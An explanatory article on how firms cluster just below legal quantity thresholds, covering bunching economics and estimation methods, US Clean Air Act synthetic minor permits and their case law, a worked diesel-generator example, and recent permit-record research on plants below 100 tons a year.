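# Bunching below regulatory thresholds: synthetic minor permits, toxic release reporting and AI training compute

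## How a quantity threshold leads firms to stop just below it

Bunching is the clustering of firms, plants or people just below a quantity at which a legal rule begins to apply. Economists first measured it in income tax records and now look for it wherever a law sets a numerical threshold. Environmental law has many such thresholds. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) lists cutoffs of 10,000 customers in the US Safe Drinking Water Act, 2,500 animals for livestock farms under the Clean Water Act, and 100 tons of a pollutant a year in the Clean Air Act. Some recent AI laws set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model.

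A threshold (also called a trigger or cutoff) is the level set by law, and the running variable is the quantity compared with it. The running variable is often only a proxy for the harm. For example, the Clean Air Act's 100-ton threshold applies to a plant's potential to emit, which is the most it could emit in a year given its design and legal limits, so a plant that emits very little can still be over the threshold.

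Legislators have practical reasons to use quantity thresholds. An inspector can compare a site's quantity with the threshold without working out how harmful the site is. Compliance also has fixed costs, such as completing a permit application, which weigh more heavily on small firms. Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, writing about size thresholds in Pakistan, say such policies aim mainly to shield small firms, and also to lower administrative costs. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004) describes two US federal laws that require agencies to consider exemptions or lighter standards for small businesses. Where a few big sites produce most of the pollution, a high threshold also covers most of it with few permits.

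That last argument is weaker than it looks. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) points out that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm because the law exempts them and because the exemption shifts harmful activity to them. His opening example is China's decision to shut down small businesses that caused a disproportionate share of its water pollution.

### The notch and the marginal firm

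A threshold usually creates a notch, which is a jump in total cost at the line. At a kink, by contrast, only the cost of each further unit changes. A tax of 10% on income up to 300,000 rupees and 12.5% on income above that has a kink, and the first rupee over the line adds almost nothing to the tax bill. If the 12.5% instead applies to the whole income once it passes 300,000, the tax has a notch, and one extra rupee of income adds 7,500 rupees in tax. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied Pakistan's income tax in years when it worked this way, with thirteen notches in the schedule for the self-employed alone.

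A hypothetical pollution rule shows how a notch affects a whole industry. A plant at 100 tons a year or more is classed as "major" and pays a fixed $60,000 a year for permits, monitoring and reports. Holding output x tons below the plant's preferred level costs it 100x² dollars a year, or $100 for one ton, $10,000 for ten and $40,000 for twenty. Each additional ton costs more because the plant cuts its least profitable production first.

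| Emissions the plant would prefer (tons a year) | Cost of stopping at 100 | Cost of major status | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | none | $60,000 | stays at 95 |
| 105 | $2,500 | $60,000 | stops at 100 |
| 115 | $22,500 | $60,000 | stops at 100 |
| 124 | $57,600 | $60,000 | stops at 100 |
| 125 | $62,500 | $60,000 | crosses |
| 140 | $160,000 | $60,000 | crosses |

The choice flips where 100x² equals 60,000, which puts x at about 24.5. A plant that would prefer 124.5 tons is the marginal firm: it loses the same amount either way. (Strictly, plants stop a hair under 100, since the rule applies at 100.)

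Suppose that without the rule there would be ten plants for every ton between 50 and 150, so a histogram of plants by size would be flat. With the rule, the roughly 245 plants that would have been between 100 and 124.5 tons all cluster at the 100-ton line. The histogram then has a spike at the line, a gap up to 124.5 tons, and an unchanged tail above that, where plants pay the $60,000 and stay the same size. Kaplow derives the same three groups from a more general model, in which the most productive firms accept regulation, moderately productive firms cluster at the exemption, and the least productive would stay below it anyway.

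The plants in the spike cut a total of 3,000 tons, at a cost of about $4.9 million, but the threshold spreads these cuts unevenly. A plant that would otherwise emit 101 tons cuts one ton for $100, the marginal plant pays about $4,800 for the last ton it cuts, and a plant at 126 tons cuts nothing. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, a survey of notches in tax systems, describes the same unevenness in the US Gas Guzzler Tax on cars with high fuel consumption. The tax falls in steps as fuel economy improves, so the last tenth of a mile per gallon needed to reach a step saves about $800 on average. Under a smooth charge matched to the environmental benefit, the same tenth would save about $80. A slight improvement to a car in the middle of a step saves nothing.

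Slemrod concludes that notches, where obligations jump at a threshold, are worse than smooth schedules unless administrative cost or visibility justifies them, which he accepts it may. A threshold also limits disputes to the parties near it, although those parties will fight harder. Some rules cannot be made smooth, since a plant cannot hold 40% of a permit.

Real histograms are messier than the invented one. In Ozaltun and colleagues' model, major plants also face a higher cost for every ton they emit, so plants in the tail shrink somewhat too. The model also includes noise, because plants cannot hit a target exactly, and this turns the spike into a hump and partly fills the gap.

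Effects that build up over time can distort the bunching pattern more than noise does. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied a Finnish payroll tax that from 1973 to 2009 charged firms a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher once their yearly capital depreciation passed €50,500. A firm that holds back this year starts next year from a lower base, and the lost growth adds up over decades. They estimate that the notch cut the number of firms above the threshold by 18%, and the shortfall extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold. The untouched tail in the worked example is therefore reasonable for a one-time choice but unrealistic for firms that would have kept growing, and a researcher who looks only near the threshold can miss most of its effect.

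### Measuring the spike

Economists can't observe the histogram that would exist without the rule, so they estimate it and call the estimate the counterfactual density. Emmanuel Saez began this line of work with a 2010 study of kinks in the US tax system. Among the income tax brackets, he found clustering only at the point where tax liability starts. Notches give a stronger incentive than kinks, and they produce both an excess below the threshold and a deficit above it. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) sets out the method for using both. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the studies that followed.

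Kleven and Waseem sort taxpayers into income bins 100 rupees wide and count the people in each. They exclude the bins on both sides of the notch, where the rule has clearly distorted the counts, and fit a smooth polynomial curve to the rest. They then extend the curve across the excluded bins to estimate the counterfactual density. The excess is the number of people below the notch in excess of the curve, and the deficit is the shortfall above the notch. At the Pakistani notches where they could measure it precisely, the excess was 16 to 44 times the height of the curve.

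Kleven and Waseem also estimated how many taxpayers failed to react. Just above a notch is a range of incomes where a taxpayer would take home more by earning less. If everyone were attentive and had full control over their income, that range would be empty. Instead, it still held 50 to 80% of the self-employed people the curve predicted, and about 90% of the wage earners. Kleven and Waseem infer that without inattention and limited control over income, the spikes would be two to five times larger for the self-employed and ten times larger for wage earners.

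A researcher can estimate the cost of the rule from the size of the spike. In the invented industry, 245 extra plants divided by ten plants per ton gives 24.5 tons, which is how far the marginal firm cut back to reach the threshold. The cost formula converts 24.5 tons into $60,000. The example supplied that formula, but in practice the researcher has to assume one. Two studies of French labor law show how much the result depends on that assumption. Both fit a model to firm sizes around 50 employees, where many French rules start to apply. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, put the cost of the rules at the equivalent of a 2.3% variable tax. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, get a one-time cost of about a year's average salary plus a 0.04% payroll tax.

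Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) generalize the complaint in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. If the researcher places no restriction on how people's preferences vary, the amount of bunching carries no information about how strongly people respond to tax rates. A big spike could come from very responsive people, or from many people who wanted to be near that point anyway. This is a serious objection to the cost estimates. It is a much weaker objection to the simpler finding that a rule changed somebody's behavior, provided the researcher can compare the data with a time or place where the rule did not apply.

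Comparisons from before and after a threshold is introduced or removed are the best evidence in this literature. When a 2008 reform removed notches for Pakistani wage earners, Kleven and Waseem found that the spikes and deficits at the old cutoffs disappeared. Jysmä and colleagues used data from when a Finnish notch was still in force to predict the distribution without it, and their prediction closely matched the distribution after the notch was abolished. For pollution, *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* reports that facilities in California clustered near the emissions threshold of the state's carbon market after regulation began.

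### Four ways to be below a line

The harm from bunching depends almost entirely on how firms got below the threshold, which can't be determined from a spike in the number of firms just below it.

A firm can stay below a threshold by cutting the activity itself, as the plants in the worked example do. This lowers emissions at that site, but it also exempts the firm from whatever the rule would have required. In Kaplow's model, whether the exemption leads to a better outcome depends on how much harm the rule would have prevented. Suppose a factory would make 120 units under regulation but makes 100 to stay exempt, and each unregulated unit does one unit of harm. If the rule removes 10% of the harm per unit, the regulated factory does 108 units of harm and the exempt one does 100, so stopping short is better. If the rule removes 30%, the regulated factory does only 84 units of harm, so stopping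 short is worse. The outcome also depends on who makes the other 20 units. Kaplow cites US evidence that production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that air quality suffered.

A plant can instead keep its equipment and accept a legal cap on what it may do, such as a synthetic minor permit under the Clean Air Act. The permit's effect depends on how far the plant's emissions were already below its capacity. A plant that could emit 130 tons but runs a single shift and emits 45 can accept a limit of 99 without changing its operations, though it gives up the option of a second shift. A plant that emits 125 must cut 26 tons to meet the same limit. Both appear in the records at 99, and in the second case the air improves only if the plant obeys the limit.

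Splitting an activity into smaller units can keep each one below a threshold without reducing the total. In 2010, Jerusalem's property tax was 40.68 shekels per square meter on apartments of up to 120 square meters and 54.70 on larger ones, with the higher rate applying to the whole floor area. Slemrod repeats a story that some families bought two adjoining apartments under the limit and knocked down the wall between them, while the city's records still showed two small apartments. Similarly, two neighboring plants that emit 60 tons each release as much into the local air as one plant that emits 120, but neither reaches a 100-ton threshold unless the law adds them together.

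The fourth option is to change how the quantity is measured, or which category it falls in. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon came on the market. Firms can also change the timing. Wall Street firms had been paying a third of their bonuses at the end of the year and two thirds at the start of the next, but they reversed the proportions to get ahead of a US tax increase in 1993. Slemrod ranks timing as the easiest response to provoke, followed by accounting changes and then real changes in behavior. Changes in measurement, category or timing need not reduce any harm, and where a rule exists to gather information, a change in measurement directly defeats its purpose.

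Telling the four apart requires a second measurement that the party does not control in the same way. Kleven and Waseem compared the income that wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported, and concluded that about two thirds of the wage earners' response was real. For air pollution, Ozaltun and colleagues compared the potential to emit in each plant's permit with the plant's actual emissions.

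### When spikes are large, and when they mislead

The size of the notch matters most. In the worked example, the maximum distance above the threshold from which plants will drop below it grows with the square root of the cost of being above it. That distance is about 12 tons when the cost is $15,000 a year, 24.5 tons at $60,000 and 49 tons at $240,000. The Pakistani data fit the general pattern, with more clustering where the tax rate jumped by 2.5 percentage points than at a neighboring notch where it jumped by one.

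Parties also need fine control over the quantity the threshold applies to. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, by Anagol, Davids and colleagues, models people who can choose from only a few opportunities, such as whole contracts. They cluster loosely near the threshold, and some cannot get below it. Weak checking contributes to a spike just below the threshold because it lets parties safely use easy responses such as relabeling, late recording and optimistic calculations. Self-employed Pakistanis, whose incomes nobody else reported to the tax office, bunched far more than wage earners did, although they also had more freedom to adjust their actual earnings.

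A spike is also visible only if enough parties are near the threshold. If there are ten plants per ton, 245 plants are missing from the gap in the example. If there is one plant for every ten tons, each plant has the same incentive, but only two or three are missing, which could easily be chance.

Even a large spike may have nothing to do with the rule, because legislators often set thresholds at round numbers and people tend to report round numbers anyway. Almost 60% of the self-employed in Kleven and Waseem's data reported incomes in even thousands, and there was a sizable spike at 250,000 rupees, where no notch existed. They attributed this rounding to poor record-keeping, and used the spikes at round numbers without a notch to estimate how much rounding contributed to the spikes at notches. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch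 at Round Numbers*, also found heavy clustering in administrative wage records, which faulty recall cannot explain, and attributed it mainly to employers who do not bother to fine-tune pay.

In industrial data, too, plants can cluster just below a threshold without having aimed for it. Boilers and engines come in standard sizes, and a popular model may happen to put its buyers at 95 tons. A consultant may use one template for every client. A manufacturer may even have designed the popular model around the threshold. In that case the rule did cause the spike, but the plants that bought the model may never have considered the threshold.

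## How a synthetic minor permit keeps a plant out of major-source rules

The Clean Air Act puts its heaviest obligations on plants with the largest potential to emit, or PTE. Pollution controls and restrictions on operating hours or on the materials a plant burns or processes lower its PTE only if they are legally enforceable. A factory that has never run at night therefore counts as running all night unless a permit forbids night operation.

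A major source is a plant whose PTE reaches the threshold. A true minor source, which permit writers also call a natural minor, needs no legal limit to stay below the threshold because its equipment is too small to reach it. A synthetic minor source has equipment that could reach the threshold but has accepted enforceable limits that keep its PTE below it. *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements*, a rule the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in July 2026, restates these distinctions and describes the limits as voluntary. Plants request the limits to avoid major status.

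Synthetic minor sources outnumber major sources by more than two to one. The EPA Office of Inspector General counted 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major sources in 2019 (*EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting*, 2021). Natural gas extraction had the most synthetic minor sources (2,220), followed by crude oil extraction (2,212) and asphalt paving manufacture (1,990). Landlords of residential buildings had 725, presumably because of the buildings' boilers.

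### The thresholds

The threshold depends on the program, the pollutant and the place. All of the figures below are in US tons of 2,000 pounds.

| Program | Applies to | Major-source threshold (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Title V operating permits | plants in operation | 100 of a regulated pollutant, lower in some polluted areas |
| Prevention of Significant Deterioration | new construction and large changes in clean areas | 250, or 100 in 28 listed industries |
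| Nonattainment New Source Review | new construction and large changes in polluted areas | 100, lower where the air is worse |
| Section 112 air toxics | plants emitting hazardous air pollutants (HAPs) | 10 of any one HAP, or 25 of all HAPs together |

An area is "clean" if it meets the national health standard for a given pollutant and "polluted" if it does not. For ozone, the Act lowers the threshold in steps as the air gets worse. A plant emitting nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, is major at 100 tons in a moderately polluted area, 50 in a "serious" one, 25 in a "severe" one and 10 in an "extreme" one.

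Agencies apply the thresholds one pollutant at a time, so a plant can be major for carbon monoxide and a synthetic minor for nitrogen oxides. They also add together the emissions from the equipment on a site, so an owner can't get under a threshold by getting a separate permit for each boiler. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, says that activities form a single source if they are under common control, on contiguous or adjacent properties, and in the same major industrial group. Two sites a few miles apart may count separately, even if they do the same work for the same owner.

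### What a plant avoids

Control technology is usually the most expensive consequence of major status. A new major source in a clean area must install the best available control technology, which the permitting agency chooses case by case after weighing costs. In a polluted area, the plant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, which is set with much less regard for cost. It must also obtain offsets, which are emission cuts at other plants that more than cancel its own emissions. For ozone, the required ratio runs from 1.1 tons of cuts per new ton of emissions in the least polluted of these areas to 1.5 in the most polluted. Major sources of HAPs must also meet separate standards, which EPA bases on the best-controlled plants in each industry.

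Major status also makes permitting slower and more public. A Title V permit collects every Clean Air Act requirement that applies to the plant into one document and adds monitoring, recordkeeping and reporting requirements. EPA has up to 45 days to review a proposed permit, and the public then has 60 days to petition the agency to object, as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026) describes. EPA's monitoring strategy also generally calls for a full evaluation of a major source every two years, compared with every five years for synthetic minors that emit, or could emit, at least 80% of a threshold.

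In comments on an EPA proposal, the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency (2007) described the permit costs of Associated Finishing, a metal-coating shop in Mankato that first got a Title V permit in 1997. The application cost $12,300, and compliance then took about 220 staff hours a year, costing $8,695. The shop later adopted more efficient paint guns and steered some customers toward powder coating. These changes let it get a synthetic minor permit before a federal HAP standard for metal coating took effect, so the standard never applied to it. The shop no longer had to renew a Title V permit every five years, but its staff spent just as much time tracking emissions. Its permit bills were far below the $60,000 a year in the previous section's invented example. At larger plants, equipment and delay probably account for most of the notch.

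Minor status also helps when a plant expands. At a major source, a change triggers major review if it adds a "significant" amount of a pollutant, which for nitrogen oxides is 40 tons a year. EPA explains that a change at a minor source triggers that review only if the change alone reaches the full major-source threshold. A minor plant in a clean area can therefore add 90 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in one project without major review. This advantage is partly temporary, because an expansion that large may make the plant a major source for its next project.

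Minor sources are still regulated. Each state must review the construction of new minor sources as far as necessary to meet the national air standards. The federal requirements for these review programs are looser than those for major-source programs, and the programs vary more from state to state.

### Writing the limit

The applicant first calculates the plant's PTE without the proposed limit. For each piece of equipment, the applicant multiplies an emission rate by the maximum hours or output, then adds up the results. Few plants measure every pollutant continuously, so the rate often comes from an emission factor, a representative figure such as grams of nitrogen oxides per unit of fuel burned. A plant with no limit on its hours normally has to count all 8,760 hours in the year.

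The operator then chooses how to lower the plant's PTE. The Inspector General gives the example of a new facility that lowers its PTE from 150 tons to 95. If its emissions are proportional to running time, the facility could accept a limit of about 5,550 hours a year. It could instead process 37% less material or install a control device that removes 37% of the pollutant. A seasonal business loses little by limiting its hours, but the operator of a plant that runs around the clock will probably prefer the device.

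The permit writer then has to turn that choice into a limit that an inspector can check. EPA calls this practical enforceability. A January 1995 EPA memo, which the Minnesota agency quotes, gives it three elements:

- a technically accurate limit, and the parts of the plant it covers
- the time period over which the limit applies
- the method for determining compliance, including monitoring, records and reports

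For the 150-ton facility, a workable condition might allow 5,550 operating hours in any 12 consecutive months, counted by a non-resettable meter and logged monthly. If the plant relies on a control device instead, the permit needs conditions that show whether the device is working, such as a minimum temperature for an incinerator.

Imprecise emissions estimates also limit how close to the threshold a plant's permit limit should be. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency objected to the many state permits with HAP limits of 9.9 and 24.9 tons. Plants often calculate these emissions monthly from material purchases and safety data sheets, a method too crude to distinguish 9.9 tons from 10. Minnesota's standardized "capped permit" leaves more room. One version caps most common pollutants at 90 tons, any single HAP at 9 tons and all HAPs combined at 20 tons. Plants with that permit have the same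 caps whether they emit 30 tons or 85, so a cluster of permit limits at 90 tons in the state's records would be partly a result of the standardized permit.

A state or local agency issues the permit, usually under a program that EPA has approved. Some plants get an individual permit, while others sign up to a general permit or a "permit by rule", which sets the same conditions for a category of similar plants. Federal regulations currently require 30 days for public comment on new minor sources as well as major ones. EPA's July 2026 proposal would drop that requirement for minor sources and let each state decide whether to hold a comment period. A plant that breaks a limit in its permit risks an order or a fine, and citizens can sue it.

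### Why a bare tonnage cap is not enough

If the permit said only that the plant may not emit more than 99 tons a year, an inspector who visited in March couldn't check compliance, because there would be no annual total yet. Records of fuel use or operating hours can show whether the plant is on course to exceed the limit, but the permit has to require the plant to keep them. The EPA Office of Inspector General notes that even a monthly limit has this weakness, since an inspector can verify it only at the end of a month. A fault that raises emissions may also go unnoticed for months.

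Under a limit of 99 tons per calendar year, a plant could emit 99 tons from July to December and another 99 tons from January to June, for a total of 198 tons in 12 consecutive months. EPA therefore asks for annual limits to use a rolling total, which the plant recalculates each month from the previous 12 months.

A cap alone also doesn't specify how to calculate emissions. If the usual calculation puts the plant at 104 tons, the owner can look for a lower emission factor that gives 97. The Inspector General raised this risk after auditing natural gas permits, many of which did not fully meet EPA's guidance.

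### How the courts and EPA decided which limits count

Synthetic minor permits depend on *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), in which the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that EPA must account for the pollution controls designed into a plant when calculating its potential emissions. In its 1978 regulations for clean areas, EPA had calculated those emissions as if the plant had no controls, so a plant with efficient filters could count as major because of dust it never released. The court reasoned that Congress had aimed these rules at plants large enough to afford to comply and responsible, as a group, for most of the pollution.

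In 1980, EPA revised its definition of a plant's "potential to emit" to take account of control equipment and restrictions on hours and materials. These limits had to be "federally enforceable", meaning that EPA and private citizens could enforce them as well as the state. A plant could then fall below the major-source threshold by accepting limits on its hours or materials, without changing its equipment.

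In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific* (1987), the federal government sued the company over two wood-panel plants in Colorado, and the company relied on state permits that limited the plants' emissions. The district court held that a plant's PTE should reflect restrictions on operating hours or on the amount of material burned or produced, but not blanket limits on actual emissions, even federally enforceable ones. Regulators would find blanket limits nearly impossible to verify. If the company had won, any plant could have become minor by promising to emit less than the threshold, and there would have been little difference between potential and actual emissions.

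EPA based its 1989 guidance on that decision. As Gibson Dunn summarizes it, the guidance required a limit to come from EPA itself or from a state acting under an EPA-approved program or plan, and to be enforceable as a practical matter. In most cases the permit had to limit production or operation alongside any limit on emissions, generally over periods no longer than a month. EPA allowed rolling annual limits for plants whose output varies unpredictably, and short-term emission limits for some plants that monitor their emissions continuously.

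The 1989 guidance also dealt with sham permits, which don't reflect how the owner plans to operate. For example, a developer in a hurry might accept a tight limit on hours, start building under a quick minor permit, and apply to lift the limit once the plant was running. EPA said such a permit gives no protection from major-source review, and suggested that investigators compare the permit with loan applications and sales projections. Relaxing a limit can have consequences even for an owner who accepted it honestly. If the relaxation alone makes the plant major, the regulations require it to go through major-source review as though construction had not yet begun, which may mean adding controls to a finished plant.

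Industry groups then challenged the federal-enforceability requirement. In *National Mining Association v. EPA* (1995), a case about HAPs, the D.C. Circuit held that EPA had not justified ignoring effective state and local limits just because the federal government could not enforce them. The statute requires EPA to consider a plant's controls, and the court reasoned that what matters is whether those controls work. The court sent the definition back to EPA. It applied the same reasoning to the construction permit rules in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1995) and to Title V in *Clean Air Implementation Project v. EPA* (1996), and struck down the federal-enforceability requirement in both cases.

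EPA responded in January 1996 with an interim policy under which agencies were to accept limits that were either federally enforceable or "legally and practicably enforceable" by a state or local agency. The rulings left the requirement of practical enforceability in place, and it arguably matters more when a state is the only enforcer. In 2007 the Minnesota agency was still asking for a formal definition to replace the policy. It complained that differences between states led to long negotiations with companies with plants in several states.

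The definition of potential to emit (PTE) is still unsettled in 2026. EPA's 2020 rule on the reclassification of HAP sources removed the word "federally" from the definition in 40 CFR 63.2, the section that governs HAPs, and states and environmental groups challenged the rule. On November 12, 2025, the D.C. Circuit moved the dispute over the PTE definition into a separate case, No. 25-1259, and put it on hold, according to *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, a tracker from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The rest of the challenge went ahead, and the environmental groups' opening brief was due in January 2026, according to Inside EPA's *D.C. Circuit sets schedule in air toxics reclassification case* (2025). EPA does not appear to have issued a new definition for the other programs, whose regulations still contain the older wording.

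For most plants, it makes little practical difference whether a limit must be federally enforceable, because a permit from an EPA-approved state program already is. The question matters for limits that exist only in state or local law. If those count, a plant can avoid major status with a limit that neither EPA nor a citizen can enforce under federal law, and compliance depends on how closely the state monitors the plant.

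### Forty generators

Suppose a site has forty diesel backup generators, each emitting 17.6 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour at full power. Together they emit 704 kilograms an hour, or about 0.776 tons. If they ran all year, they would emit roughly 6,800 tons.

In a September 1995 memo, EPA recommended calculating the PTE of emergency generators as if they ran 500 hours a year rather than all year. This default applies only to generators whose sole purpose is to supply power when the utility fails, and a permitting agency can use a different figure if the facts support one. At 500 hours each, the fleet has a PTE of about 388 tons, so it would need a Title V permit and would exceed the 250-ton threshold for new construction in a clean area.

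A limit on hours brings the total down in direct proportion.

| Threshold for the site (tons a year) | Hours at which the fleet reaches it, per generator |
|---|---|
| 250 | 322 |
| 100 | 129 |
| 50 | 64 |
| 25 | 32 |
| 10 | 13 |

A cap of 128 hours per generator gives a PTE of just over 99 tons. Staying at 90 tons, as in Minnesota's capped permit, would require a cap of just under 116 hours. The permit could instead set one limit for the whole fleet, 5,120 engine-hours in any 12 months, which gives the same total as the 128-hour cap but lets a few generators run much longer than the rest. Either way, each engine needs an hour meter, and someone has to total the readings every month.

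The result depends heavily on the assumed emission rate of 17.6 kilograms an hour. That is the rate for a 2,750-kilowatt engine emitting exactly 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, the federal Tier 2 limit for large diesel engines. The limit covers nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons together. It is also a weighted average over several engine loads, so an engine that meets it can emit more than 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour at full power. If the true rate were 25% higher, a fleet that ran the full 128 hours would emit 124 tons. EPA's general emission factor for large diesel engines without controls is more than twice as high, at about 40 kilograms an hour for an engine this size. With that factor, the PTE at 500 hours would be about 885 tons and the cap would have to be about 56 hours.

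Catalytic equipment that removed 90% of the nitrogen oxides would also work, bringing the fleet to about 39 tons at the full 500 hours. But an owner who expects to run the generators only for tests and occasional outages will usually choose the limit on hours instead, because it costs almost nothing. Data center developers face this choice on a large scale, and the guidance that EPA collected for them in December 2025 includes material on limiting PTE.

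### A bargain or a way around the controls

Defenders of synthetic minor permits can point out that Congress put the thresholds in the statute. If the purpose was to regulate large plants, as the court said in *Alabama Power*, then the rules were not aimed at a plant that binds itself to stay small. EPA took the same view in its January 1995 memo, writing that sources could "legally avoid" Title V requirements by accepting federally enforceable limits. In return, the plant loses the right to run at full capacity and risks fines if it does. The threshold can also motivate real reductions. The Minnesota agency said its small-business advisers had seen firms drop plans to cut pollution because the old federal policy would have kept them in Title V even after the cuts. Associated Finishing changed its process in time and was able to leave Title V.

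Critics compare the synthetic minor with the major source it would otherwise have been. Best available control technology lowers emissions for every hour a plant runs and can take a large plant far below the threshold, whereas an annual cap does not lower the hourly rate and lets the plant emit almost up to the threshold. The Minnesota agency worried about this difference for HAPs, some of which can harm people after short exposures. Synthetic minors can also be large polluters, particularly those at 80% or more of a threshold.

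The forty generators fit either description, depending on how much the site would run them without the cap. If each ran 20 hours a year, the fleet would emit about 16 tons with or without the cap. In a year with a long blackout and 200 hours of running, the uncapped fleet would emit 155 tons. Under the cap, the owner would have to shut generators down or break the permit.

The comparison also depends on what the agency would have required of a major source. If it would have required catalytic controls, the capped fleet emits ten times as much per hour of operation as a fleet with those controls. But agencies have often accepted ordinary Tier 2 engines with a limit on hours as the best available technology for emergency generators. In that case, the synthetic minor permit results in much the same equipment and emissions as a major-source permit, and the owner mostly avoids the longer permitting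 process.

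## Plants just below 100 tons a year: the evidence from permit records

State permit files record each plant's PTE, so they can show whether plants cluster just below the major-source threshold. Ozaltun and two colleagues, all economists at the University of California, Berkeley, collected these files and found heavy bunching, in what they describe as the first plant-level analysis of PTE. The results come from slides dated September 2025, and in August 2026 Shapiro, one of the three, still listed the project on his website as work in progress.

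### What the permits show

The data cover 46,348 facilities in nine states and 426,968 facility-years, or about nine years per facility. Illinois supplies about half of the records and Louisiana about a fifth. A plant that keeps the same permit for nine years probably counts nine times, so the number of separate decisions is much smaller than 426,968.

For each plant, the economists use the pollutant whose PTE is highest relative to its threshold, so a plant with 99 tons of nitrogen oxides and 40 tons of carbon monoxide is recorded at 99 tons. Volatile organic compounds (VOCs), such as solvent and fuel vapors, account for 40% of the records, and particulate matter and nitrogen oxides for a little under a quarter each.

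About 82% of the records fall under a 100-ton threshold and 15% under a 25-ton threshold, which applies in some areas with bad ozone pollution. The remaining 2% fall under the 10-ton threshold of California's South Coast district, in and around Los Angeles. The economists draw a separate histogram for each group, which helps distinguish the rule's effect from the effects of round numbers and standard equipment sizes. If plants clustered at 95 tons because many had bought the same boiler, the cluster would appear there in all three groups, whereas a cluster caused by the rule should move with the threshold.

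The three economists report "substantial bunching around major source thresholds" in an abstract for *New Frontiers in Environmental Economics*, a 2025 American Economic Association conference session, and infer that firms design plants to avoid major status. They don't give a count of the extra plants at each threshold, and the 10-ton histogram is based on only about 8,500 facility-years.

Enforcement also jumps at the threshold. The economists combine inspections, violations, penalties and other measures into one index, which is about 0.5 standard deviations higher for major sources. Part of that gap is automatic, because Title V plants must certify their compliance every year and certifications count toward the index. EPA also plans more frequent full evaluations of major sources, and more inspections will turn up more violations. The gap therefore confirms that a plant gets much more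 attention from regulators once it crosses the threshold, but it is poor evidence that plants above the threshold behave worse.

### The model behind the estimates

To get from a spike to a cost, Ozaltun and colleagues model plants that differ in productivity. Each plant chooses how much to produce and how much of its potential output to give up for pollution control. It pays a price for each ton of PTE, and a major plant pays a higher price plus a fixed cost:

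profit = pq − wn − τP − F

Here pq is revenue, wn is the wage bill, P is the plant's PTE and τ is the price per ton. The fixed cost F applies only above the threshold, where τ also rises from τ₀ to τ₁. These are notional prices that stand for everything that makes an extra ton costly to the plant, such as tighter control requirements or the need to buy offsets.

In the model, the parameter β sets how much output a plant must give up to cut its emissions. When β is 0.05, giving up the first 1% of output cuts emissions by about 18%, so a plant can get below the threshold with a much smaller percentage cut in output than in emissions.

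The economists then search for the values that make the observed PTE figures most probable. They estimate that, without noise, the gap above the threshold would end at 123.6 tons (standard error 1.6 tons), the PTE of the smallest plant to accept major status.

The gap understates how far plants shrink, because the higher price per ton also makes major plants smaller. Above the gap, the model fits about 13% fewer plants at each size than the curve for minor plants predicts. The model's equations then imply that a plant accepting major status has a PTE about 24% lower than it would choose at the minor-source price. The marginal plant would therefore have chosen about 163 tons if minor-source rules applied at every size. For major plants to shrink this much, their price per ton would have to be roughly 25 to 30% higher.

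The same equations imply that, before noise is added, the spike contains as many plants as a 43-ton-wide band would at the density just below the threshold.

The estimate for noise is 0.076 in logs, so about two thirds of plants end up within 8% of the potential to emit (PTE) they aim for. A plant aiming for 100 tons would typically land between 93 and 108. This noise term describes permits awkwardly, because a real plant that wants to be minor can ask for a limit of 99 tons and get exactly that. The noise is also symmetric, so half of the plants aiming for 100 tons land above it but still count as minor in the model. The term may partly reflect safety margins, like the 90-ton caps in Minnesota's standardized permit, and partly errors in the data.

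### What the pollution prices rest on

Ozaltun and colleagues also give preliminary prices for three pollutants. The last column of this table multiplies each price by the average plant's emissions.

| Pollutant | Average emissions (tons a year) | Implied price per ton | Price times emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter | 8 | $2,961 | $23,688 |
| VOCs | 13 | $1,822 | $23,686 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 65 | $364 | $23,660 |

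The products are almost identical because of how the economists calculate the prices. Their formula is

τ = (1/ρ) × β/(1 − β) × wn/e

where ρ is the ratio of PTE to actual emissions and e is average emissions. They start from the same payroll for every pollutant, 38 workers at $52,915 each, or about $2 million a year. They multiply it by the same constant and divide by average emissions. Particulate matter comes out eight times as expensive as nitrogen oxides only because the average plant emits about an eighth as much of it. The prices contain no separate information about what filters or low-emission burners cost, and the formula uses neither the position nor the size of the spike.

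In the profit equation, the plant pays τ on each ton of PTE rather than each ton it emits. A typical plant has about five tons of PTE for every ton it emits, so on that reading the price for nitrogen oxides is closer to $1,800 per ton actually emitted. The economists seem unsure of the VOC figure, which appears as "$1,000?" in the summary at the front of the slides.

The fixed cost of major status has no published dollar estimate yet, and the policy comparisons are also pending. Ozaltun and colleagues plan to simulate five alternatives:

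- treating every plant as minor
- treating every plant as major
- treating every plant as minor while holding average PTE at its current level
- setting the best possible fixed cost
- setting the best possible threshold

The researchers are waiting for clearance to publish results based on confidential Census Bureau data. Until then, readers can't judge from the study whether the threshold's benefits for air quality justify its cost.

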